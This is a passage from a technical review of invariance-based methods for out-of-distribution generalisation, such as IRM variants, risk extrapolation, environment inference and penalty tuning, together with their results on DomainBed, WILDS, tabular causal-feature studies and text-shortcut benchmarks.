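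## Repaired and alternative invariance objectives, 2020 to 2026

Exact IRM avoids some of IRMv1's failures but is too hard to solve, so researchers first looked for easier problems with similar solutions. Later, they changed the invariance condition itself or tried to do without environment labels.

### Avoiding the two-level problem

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, turned IRM's condition into a game in which the environments are the players. Each of the m training environments has its own classifier w_e on top of a shared representation Φ, and the prediction comes from their average:

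w_av = (1/m) Σ_e w_e

Training updates each environment's classifier in turn to reduce that environment's error, R_e(w_av∘Φ), while the other classifiers stay fixed. The game is at a *Nash equilibrium* when no environment can reduce its error by changing only its own classifier.

At an equilibrium, the average classifier w_av meets IRM's condition. If some classifier v had a smaller error than w_av in environment e, changing e's classifier to m·v minus the sum of the others would make the average equal to v and reduce the error in e, which is impossible at an equilibrium. The argument also holds for nonlinear classifiers if sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted.

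An equilibrium may not exist, though. In the opening regression with both inputs as features, the first environment moves the average weight on X2 towards 10/11 and the second moves it towards 20/21. Each can always undo the other's change, so there is no equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for linear classifiers with bounded weights, but the average is guaranteed to be invariant only if no weight is at its bound.

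Training oscillated in their experiments too. On coloured images of clothing, training accuracy alternated between about 88%, when the predictions followed colour closely, and 75%, when they hardly did. The researchers stopped training in the less accurate state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This rule depends on the invariant predictor being the less accurate one. On Coloured MNIST, with the representation fixed to the raw image, the game reached 59.9% test accuracy, compared with 62.8% for IRM, and its results varied much less between runs. When the researchers also trained the representation, accuracy was 49.1%, about the same as guessing.

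*Risk extrapolation* compares only the errors in different environments. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from robust optimisation but allow negative weights on the training errors. Their minimax version minimises the largest weighted sum of errors, where the weights add up to one and none is below λ_min. This is the same as minimising

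(1 − mλ_min) max_e R_e + λ_min Σ_e R_e

At λ_min = 0 this is ordinary robust optimisation, and as λ_min falls towards minus infinity, it forces the errors to be equal. A simpler version, V-REx, minimises the average error plus a penalty on the variance:

(1/m) Σ_e R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_m)

*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that V-REx does not follow from the extrapolation argument. At least with two environments, though, V-REx and the minimax version both penalise the gap between the two errors. The minimax version adds the gap times (½ − λ_min) to the average error, and V-REx adds the squared gap times β/2.

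On Coloured MNIST, predicting from colour gives an average training error 10 percentage points lower than predicting from the digit. However, only the colour rule's error differs between the environments, with a sample variance of 0.005, so the digit rule has the lower V-REx objective once β exceeds 20.

The opening regression gives the opposite result. By that example's error formula, a rule aX1 + bX2 has the same error at s = 10 and s = 20 only if a = 0 and b = 1. As β grows, V-REx therefore approaches the rule that predicts Y from its effect, X2. That rule has an error of 1 in both environments, while the invariant rule's error doubles from the first to the second.

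Risk extrapolation fails here because the noise in Y differs between environments. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise, and that IRM has the advantage when some environments are noisier than others. But risk extrapolation can help when only the distribution of the inputs changes, because equalising the errors can make a small model fit rare inputs better. IRM has no advantage over ERM in that case.

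### When the invariant features settle the label

A person who labels photographs of cows and camels normally looks only at the animal. Once we know the animal's shape, the background doesn't help us predict the label. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues call such invariant features *fully informative*. In the original Coloured MNIST, the digit's shape is only *partially informative*, because colour helps to predict which labels were flipped.

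In classification, IRM can have too many solutions when some features fully determine the label. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1. The label always equals the first, and the second matches the label in a share of cases that varies between environments. A rule that predicts label 1 whenever the first feature plus 0.9 times the second exceeds 0.95 makes no errors in any training environment. No classifier can improve on it, so it meets IRM's condition for classification error however many training environments there are. But if the second feature is −1 in a new environment, the rule gives the wrong label whenever the first is 1.

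Whether a method can succeed therefore depends on the *support* of each kind of feature, meaning the values it can take. Ahuja and colleagues, who proposed IB-ERM and IB-IRM, work out the cases for linear models. The table shows which methods have a guarantee for new environments. "New values" means values outside the training support.

| Task | Invariant features | What may take new values | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
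|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully or partially informative | Invariant features | No | No | No | No |
| Classification | Fully informative | Spurious features only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | Spurious features only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | Fully informative | Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | Neither | No | Yes | No | Yes |
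| Regression | Fully informative | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partially informative | Both | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The first row applies to every algorithm, including those not in the table. Its theorem assumes that the label is determined by which side of a plane the invariant features lie on, then randomly flipped at a fixed rate. If the training values of these features are bounded and leave a gap around the plane, every deterministic algorithm has an error above the flip rate in some possible environment.

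For example, let u and v be two invariant features. In training, u is either −1 or 1, v lies between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when u = 1. The rules "u > 0" and "u + v/2 > 0" fit these data equally well but disagree at u = 1, v = −4, so any prediction there is wrong under one of them. Regression avoids this problem because the slope of a linear relation can be learned from numerical targets and then extrapolated to any distance. The theorem only rules out a guarantee for all environments, so an algorithm may still do well in a particular one.

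For the second and third rows, Ahuja and colleagues add an *information bottleneck*, which favours predictors that retain less information about the input. Among predictors that meet IRM's condition and have a low enough training error, IB-IRM chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much the output varies. IB-ERM does the same without IRM's condition. If the two features in the example match in 90% of cases, keeping both takes 1.47 bits and keeping one takes 1 bit. Only the invariant feature achieves zero error on its own.

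However, selecting features for low entropy alone can favour a spurious one. Suppose the label indicates, with some noise, whether two invariant bits differ, and a third bit copies the label with an error rate that varies between environments. The third bit has lower entropy than the other two together and predicts the label better in training, so IRM's condition is needed to exclude it.

The practical version of IB-IRM limits entropy through the variance of the output, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance:

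minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R_e(w·Φ)‖² + γ Var(Φ) ]

In the paper's own tests, the bottleneck helped most where the theory predicts. On a version of Coloured MNIST with fully informative digits, the two methods with the bottleneck, IB-ERM and IB-IRM, both reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 61.5% for IRM. On the original version, IB-IRM reached 67.7% and IB-ERM only 50.2%.

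In theory, IB-IRM is the safe choice when nobody knows which kind of feature the data contain, but it was less reliable in practice. In one synthetic classification task with fully informative features and six environments, its error was 43%, while IB-ERM's was 2%. IB-IRM also inherits the weaknesses of the IRMv1 penalty. The guarantees still require linear models and invariant features that stay within their training support. Extending them to images would require recovering the underlying features from the pixels, which also needs strong assumptions.

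### Conditioning on the label instead

For squared error, a zero IRMv1 penalty means that E_e[o²] = E_e[oY] in each environment, where o is the predictor's output. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), point out that both sides can change between environments, so the equation can hold in every environment even though the relation between o and Y changes, as it did for the colour rule that Kamath and colleagues found.

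Huh and Baidya reverse the conditioning. IRM requires the mean of the label given the output to be the same in every environment. Their method, MRI, requires the mean of the output given the label to be the same:

E_e[o | Y = y] = E_e′[o | Y = y], for every label y and every pair of environments e and e′

The practical version, MRI-v1, only requires E_e[oY] to be equal across environments. With two environments, it minimises

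average training error + (μ/2) (E_1[oY] − E_2[oY])²

In the example from Kamath and colleagues, where X1 is the digit and X2 the colour, a rule o = aX1 + bX2 gives E[oY] = 0.8a + 0.6b in the first environment and 0.8a + 0.5b in the second. MRI-v1 requires these values to be equal, which happens only if b = 0, so it excludes colour and selects 0.8X1, the most accurate rule that uses the digit alone. The constraint is linear in the weights, so a linear problem with squared error has a single optimum, and training cannot get stuck at "always predict zero".

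For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature if there are more training environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough. Unlike the earlier theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues, theirs does not require Gaussian features.

However, the distributions of both the label and the invariant features must stay the same across environments, which IRM does not require. The opening regression breaks this condition because the variances of X1 and Y double from one environment to the other. In that regression, E[oY] = s(a + 2b), which is equal in both environments only if a = −2b. The most accurate rule that satisfies this is a = b = 0, so MRI-v1 always predicts zero.

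Huh and Baidya also enforced the constraints differently, using the *augmented Lagrangian method*. It adds a term that accumulates the remaining violation during training, so a moderate penalty weight is enough. This greatly improved IRMv1. On a version of Coloured MNIST with cleaner labels, MRI-v1 and IRMv1 then both reached about 90% test accuracy, but MRI-v1 had a lower cross-entropy (0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1).

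### Finding the environments

All of these objectives need environment labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer them with a two-stage method called EIIL. They first train a reference model, usually with ERM, and then keep it fixed while dividing the data into the environments that violate invariance most. They then train an invariant learner such as IRMv1 on these environments. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes the two-environment version, in which each example has an adjustable probability of belonging to either environment.

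If the reference model for Coloured MNIST uses only colour, the most extreme division puts all the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The digit still matches the label in 75% of cases in both. The relationship between colour and label therefore differs more between the inferred environments than between the real ones, which helps to explain how EIIL could match or outperform IRM when the labels were noisy enough.

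EIIL depends on its reference model relying on the spurious feature, which cannot be confirmed from the training data. Lin and colleagues tested this with MCOLOR, a dataset in which colour is the invariant feature and the digit is spurious. Each feature is as predictive overall as it is in Coloured MNIST, so ERM again relies on colour and EIIL again discards it.

| Method | Needs environment labels? | Test accuracy, Coloured MNIST (%) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (%) |
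|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

This is the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues in practice. Their own method, ZIN, uses additional information Z about each example, such as its time or place. A function ρ assigns examples to K environments using Z alone. The objective is

min over w, Φ; max over ρ, w_1, …, w_K: R(w∘Φ) + λ Σ_k [ R_k(w∘Φ) − R_k(w_k∘Φ) ]

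Here R_k is the error in inferred environment k, and w_k is a classifier fitted to that environment. The difference in brackets measures how much the error would fall if the environment had its own classifier. ZIN searches for the division into environments that makes these reductions largest, and for a representation that keeps them small even under that division.

The assumption now lies in the choice of Z. If Z is unrelated to the changes in the spurious feature, dividing the data by Z cannot reveal them. If Z is an effect of the label, like the symptom in the toxin example, dividing the data by Z can make the invariant features look unstable too.

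Methods that infer environments from a model's errors need careful tuning and early stopping, which usually require a validation set with environment labels. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) remove this requirement. XRM trains two networks on separate random halves of the data, and each also learns to imitate the other's confident mistakes on examples the other did not train on. The networks' mistakes on examples they did not train on then define the environments. XRM assumes that both networks will favour the spurious feature, and it still uses only inputs and targets, so the impossibility result applies.

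### Setting the strength of the penalty

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, observe that many of these methods minimise the training error plus λ times a penalty. They also propose a measure of how invariant a representation is, but a representation that maps every input to zero gets a perfect score. Measuring invariance is therefore not enough to choose λ.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, train λ together with the predictor. They build on work by Lai and Wang from 2024, which interprets the IRMv1 penalty as a form of *total variation*. Image processing uses this measure of how much a function changes to remove noise while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang replaced the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient. The 2025 version makes λ the output of a second network, with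 parameters Ψ, that receives the parameters of Φ as its input:

min over Φ, max over Ψ: E_w[R(w∘Φ)] + λ(Ψ, Φ) (E_w[|∇_w R(w∘Φ)|])²

Here E_w averages over classifiers representing the different environments. In the paper's experiments, the method improved on IRM's average accuracy by about two to three percentage points in four classification tasks. On house-price prediction, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.46 to 0.34.

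The theory gives less support than these results suggest. The penalty is never negative, so a larger λ never lowers the objective that the second network maximises, and only the limits of that network and of training determine how large λ gets. One theorem shows that every solution is a "semi-Nash equilibrium", but this nearly restates the minimax problem. Another proves that training converges if the k-th step has length 1/k^p with p > 1. Such steps have a finite total length (about 1.64 for p = 2), so the parameters must converge even if they never reach a solution. Neither theorem guarantees that the trained model is accurate in new environments.

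Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, ask what happens to a feature as λ grows. They borrow from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes, for example, how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it heats up. In their basic model, a feature passes through two weights, w and θ, so its effect on the prediction is β = wθ. Near zero, the training objective behaves like

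constant + (r/2) w² + (u/4) w⁴

A penalty that raises r can remove the feature completely at a finite strength. One that raises only u shrinks the feature but never quite removes it. For squared error, the size of the learned effect is

|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

where a is the strength of the feature's relation to the target, μ is the weight decay, m is the curvature of the error and γ measures how sensitive the feature is to the environment. The quadratic and quartic penalties have strengths λ₂ and λ₄.

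For example, let a = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and m = 1, with γ = 1 for a spurious feature and γ = 0.1 for a more stable one. The table gives |β| when only one penalty is active.

| Penalty strength | Spurious, quadratic | Spurious, quartic | Stable, quadratic | Stable, quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |

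At strengths between 2.4 and 24, the quadratic penalty removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one. Wang, He and Cui classify V-REx and IRM as mainly quartic. This is consistent with the opening regression, where IRMv1 left traces of the spurious feature at every finite λ. They also predict that IRM can behave erratically at large strengths because of its higher-order terms. Methods that match feature means across environments act more like the quadratic penalty.

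Experiments with small networks broadly confirmed these patterns, but the penalties damaged the stable feature earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The formula is exact only for the basic model. For other objectives, the theory describes what happens when a feature's effect is close to zero. Using it to design a penalty also requires knowing how sensitive each feature is to the environment, which a finite number of training environments does not determine without further assumptions.

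### The cost of searching for invariance

For linear regression, an exact check of invariance is easy to write down. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), whose co-authors include Yihong Gu, use one in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*. They minimise the pooled squared error plus γ times the penalty

Σ_j 1{β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e ω_e (E_e[(Y − βᵀX) X_j])²

where ω_e is the weight of environment e. The penalty is zero only if the prediction error is uncorrelated, in every environment, with each input that the rule uses. IRMv1 checks only a weighted sum of these correlations, in which they can cancel. For the zero-penalty colour rule, the average product of the error with the digit is 0.016 in the first environment, and with the colour it is −0.031. Multiplied by the rule's weights of 0.625 and 0.331, the two add up to zero, but the new penalty squares them separately and so rejects the rule.

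Because of the indicator 1{β_j ≠ 0}, minimising the penalty exactly means searching over subsets of inputs, as in ICP, which is the difficulty IRM was meant to avoid. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even with linear relations and only two environments. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

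This is a worst-case result, so particular problems may still be easy. Gu and colleagues propose an efficient method that works under additional conditions. It has a setting that moves the solution gradually from the most predictive rule towards the causal one.

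## How invariance methods did on data from new settings, 2020 to 2026

Experiments are needed to show whether real environments meet the assumptions behind these methods. In 2020 the published results could not settle this, because each paper used its own datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters. In response, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also co-written the 2019 IRM paper, introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). This software trains and tests every method under the same conditions.

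### Nine methods under equal conditions

The first version of DomainBed compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets:

- Coloured MNIST comes from the 2019 IRM paper, and Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits turned by a different angle in each environment.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain objects in different styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.
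- VLCS combines photographs from several older collections.
- Terra Incognita contains wild animals that camera traps photographed at different locations.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each environment in turn and trained on the others. For each hidden environment, they tried 20 random draws of every method's settings, such as the learning rate and IRM's λ. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. For datasets other than MNIST, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images.

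With this treatment, ERM beat the best published results on four datasets. It reached 85.7% on PACS, where the previous best was 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, where the previous best was 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, the altered images and careful tuning explain most of this, and they note that the same techniques might also improve other methods. In their own comparison, however, no method's average was more than one percentage point above ERM's.

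A later version added risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in error between environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024) write in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that no method systematically beat ERM in that version either.

### Choosing settings without the test environment

Each method produced 20 candidate networks per hidden environment, and someone has to pick one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

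- *Training-environment validation* picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-out validation* holds out each training environment in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out environments. It then retrains on all of them.
- *Test-environment validation* picks the settings with the best accuracy on examples from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, because a real learner would not have these examples.

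The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent.

| Selection rule | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST | ERM, other six | IRM, other six | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave one out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

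IRM ranks eighth of nine methods with training-environment validation and second with test-environment validation, although the candidate networks are the same. Its rank improves entirely because of Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM trails ERM by one to two points on average under every validation rule, mostly because it does about 5.5 points worse on DomainNet.

ERM scores 52% on Coloured MNIST in DomainBed, up from 17% in the 2019 experiment, because DomainBed averages over three environments, each hidden in turn. Colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in these environments, and only the 10% one is hard. When either of the others is hidden, the training data include the environment where colour is misleading, so colour is a poor guide on average and ERM learns to use the digit. Its accuracy is then about 75% in two environments and about 10% in the third, which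 averages to 53%. A network that always used the digit would average 75%.

In the hard case, selecting models by their accuracy on the training environments favours those that use colour, just as ERM does, so the model selected from IRM's 20 candidates tends to be one on which the penalty had little effect. Selecting by accuracy on the test environment favours the candidates that ignore colour.

Leave-one-out validation is poorly suited to Coloured MNIST, which has only two training environments once one is hidden. Holding out another for validation leaves a single environment, so IRM has nothing to compare. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, a network trained on either learns a colour rule that fails on the other, with an average accuracy of 15%. A network that learned nothing would score 50%, so leave-one-out validation can favour hyperparameter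 settings under which the network barely learns, which probably explains the low scores.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Like the method itself, any such rule needs an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones.

The choice of training environments can matter more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to Coloured MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in that environment, the standard methods still did far worse in the environment where the relationship between colour and label was reversed than in the others. When colour matched only 20% of the time, most of that difference disappeared. For models trained without an invariance penalty, the average match across the training environments is enough to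 explain this. With training environments of 90%, 80% and 70%, colour matches 80% of the labels overall and predicts them better than the digit does, but with 90%, 80% and 20% it matches only 63%.

### Hospitals, camera traps and satellites

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues released in 2021, collects shifts that arose in practice, which are harder to dismiss as artificial than cartoons and rotated digits. Its datasets include tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon), camera-trap photographs and satellite images.

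*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results on the WILDS benchmark as showing no consistent advantage for IRM over ordinary training (ERM). *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared its own method with results from the public leaderboard, including IRM's, and found that most methods performed about as well as ERM.

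IRM also showed no consistent advantage over ERM on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset in DomainBed, although photographs of this kind motivated the example of the cow on the beach. With training-environment validation, IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2%. IRM scored lower than ERM with leave-one-out validation (44.0% against 46.2%) and even with test-environment validation (50.9% against 52.7%).

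One possible reason is that invariance in the training environments does not carry over. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many methods learned representations that were invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones. In other cases, the representations became more invariant everywhere but less useful in unseen environments.

### Causes or all the columns?

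In tables of data, unlike in images, researchers can select the likely causes by hand. Nastl and Hardt used this to test the causal idea without relying on IRM's penalty. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the columns using published research and medical advice:

- *Causal* features almost certainly influence the target, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
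- *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones, those with influence in both directions, and those that plausibly affect the target.
- *Anticausal* features are almost certainly effects of the target.

In the diabetes prediction task, where race defined the environments, the four causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change people's weight and diet. High blood pressure was anticausal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

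Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. They tuned each method with 50 trials and chose settings by accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models using all features were the most accurate in both the training and the new environments, within the margin of error. Their accuracy did not drop more between environments, and in seven tasks it dropped significantly less than that of models using only causal features. In all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment.

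Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods on the eight tasks where these methods could run, and none of them improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. They also tried ICP on six tasks, and it returned causes in only one.

This is strong evidence against the advice to keep only known causes in such datasets. It is weaker evidence about invariance itself, because the causal sets were often very small, with only 5 of 7,491 features in two hospital tasks. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features essentially predicted the most common label for everyone. The accuracy of such a model depends only on how common that label is, so we can't use its drop in a new environment to judge whether causal relations are stable.

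Mistakes in labelling features as causal or non-causal do not seem to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Hardly any subset beat the full set of features. The exception was in predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where dropping the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors either.

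### Why extra columns help

Nastl and Hardt offer one explanation. If environments differ only in how they weight the same kinds of cases, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others, so it makes sense to approximate it with all available columns. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they depend on the target. They depend on the target in the earlier example of two hospitals, where the best guess for a patient with fever is "ill" in one and "healthy" in the other.

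Another explanation is that the supposed causes are unstable. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that several of the causal features had a different relation to the target in different environments, while some non-causal features stayed stable. If so, Nastl and Hardt's study shows that the assumptions of causal generalisation fail in these data, but not that causal predictors would do badly if the assumptions held. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, since they say that their results do not contradict the theory. The disagreement is over whether to expect the assumptions to hold in practice.

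*When Shift Happens* (2025) traces the instability to hidden common causes whose distribution changes between environments. For example, local wealth might affect both education and diabetes but be missing from the table. The best prediction from education then varies with local wealth, and a column that is neither a cause nor an effect of diabetes, such as the type of housing, could improve predictions by serving as a proxy for local wealth. The paper proves that, under such shifts, good predictions require relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones.

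Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues compare several methods using the kinds of feature set used by Nastl and Hardt, in slides for a later version of *When Shifts Happen*. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | New environment, causal features | New environment, arguably causal | New environment, all features | Training environments, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
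| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

IRM and V-REx, the simpler form of risk extrapolation, had much lower accuracy even in the training environments. IRM lost less accuracy in the new environment than the trees and the ordinary network did, but this matters little because it started so much lower. The penalties seem to have removed useful information along with whatever was unstable. The ordinary network did half a point better without the non-causal columns, so using every column is not always best, though this is a small difference.

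### Text shortcuts that reverse

IRM did much better when Grunenwald and colleagues tested it on the failure it is meant to prevent. They inserted or exaggerated a shortcut in text, varied its strength between two training environments, and reversed it in the test data. The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, the topic of a news article (AG News), and whether a film description is for a thriller or a romance (IMDB).

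The shortcuts arose in three ways:

- *Effect of the label:* they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. It matched the label in 70% of cases in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also gave 20% of the training texts a random wrong label.
- *Hidden common cause:* a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable in 1% and 10% of training cases and in every test case.
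- *Selection:* they kept more texts in which an existing property, such as length or star rating, agreed with the label. The shares were 70% and 90% in training and zero in the test.

Both methods used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. Training changed only a linear classifier on top, so any difference came from the objective. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

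| Shortcut | Task | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, reversed test | IRM, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of label | Reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Effect of label | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Effect of label | Films | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | Reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Common cause | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
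| Common cause | Films | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Films | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points in the test and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 in the training environments. The film task is anticausal, but every environment had equal numbers of thrillers and romances, which avoids the problem of changing class frequencies. IRM's advantage tended to grow as the shortcut's strength differed more between the training environments. When the strength did not differ, IRM behaved like ERM, as the theory predicts.

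Grunenwald and colleagues tried λ values of 50, 75, 100 and 125, and chose 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on the reversed data in 31 of 48 combinations. This is test-environment validation, the selection rule that also made IRM look good on Coloured MNIST.

The search results are also less favourable to IRM than the table above. Grunenwald and colleagues write that every version of IRM consistently beat ERM, but for shortcuts with a hidden common cause, ERM was ahead in their search at all four values of λ in all 12 combinations of task and label noise. Those figures average over different shortcut strengths, so they are not directly comparable with the main results, but they suggest that IRM's advantage on these shortcuts is fragile.

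Label noise also strongly affects how ERM and IRM compare. On the news task with an inserted word and no wrong labels, ERM scored 80.7% in the search and IRM with λ = 100 scored 73.3%. With 25% wrong labels, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM reached 80.5%. When the text nearly determines the label, the shortcut adds little and the penalty can do more harm than good.

### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a more natural shortcut, the correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. For pairs of professions such as physician and nurse, they resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because the profession was otherwise too easy to predict from the text. Over ten pairs, IRM raised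 average test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. On the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

The film review experiments used a dataset that links Morgan Freeman's name to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. The name matched the review's sentiment in 100% of cases in one training environment and 85% in the other. The test used three versions of each review: the original, one with the matching name, and one with the misleading name. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original reviews to those with the misleading name.

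| Method | Accuracy over all versions (%) | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 25 | 74.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A small λ made the model slightly more accurate overall and somewhat less dependent on the names. Dependence on names was lowest at λ = 75, judged by the absolute size of the two losses. Their average was smallest at λ = 100, but only because they partly cancelled. At that setting, the misleading name made positive reviews easier to classify, so the model had started to use the name in reverse. The best λ for accuracy was 10 when a tenth of the training reviews contained a substituted name, and 25 or 50 when a quarter did.

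How well invariance methods do in new settings seems to depend a lot on how the environments were formed. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but helped more when researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

### Do the benchmarks punish spurious features?

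Invariance methods may nearly tie with ERM on natural data because invariance does not help with real shifts, or because the benchmarks rarely penalise a model for using spurious features. If the benchmarks are at fault, IRM should beat ERM only when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, whereas if invariance does not help, IRM should not beat ERM even then.

DomainBed's results fit the second prediction when settings are chosen on the test environment. IRM led by 11.7 points on Coloured MNIST and trailed on the other datasets. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) notes that none of the other DomainBed datasets contains a spurious feature as strong as the one in Coloured MNIST. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about the satellite images in WILDS. The test images are several years newer than the training images,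 but this shift does not reverse a shortcut from training.

*OoD-Bench* (2021) separates *diversity shift*, where new environments contain features absent from training, from *correlation shift*, where features present in both training and new environments relate differently to the label. It estimated correlation shift at 0.00 for PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and the hospital slides, and 0.08 for DomainNet. Diversity shift ranged from 0.17 to 1.07 on the same datasets. A sketch looks different from a photograph, for example, but that does not make any feature of the photograph misleading. These numbers are estimates from trained networks, and the diversity shift estimate for the hospital slides is very uncertain. IRM did worst relative to ERM on DomainNet, so the presence of some correlation shift is not enough for IRM to beat ERM.

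*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general test. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that strong accuracy on the line should disappear under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show it.

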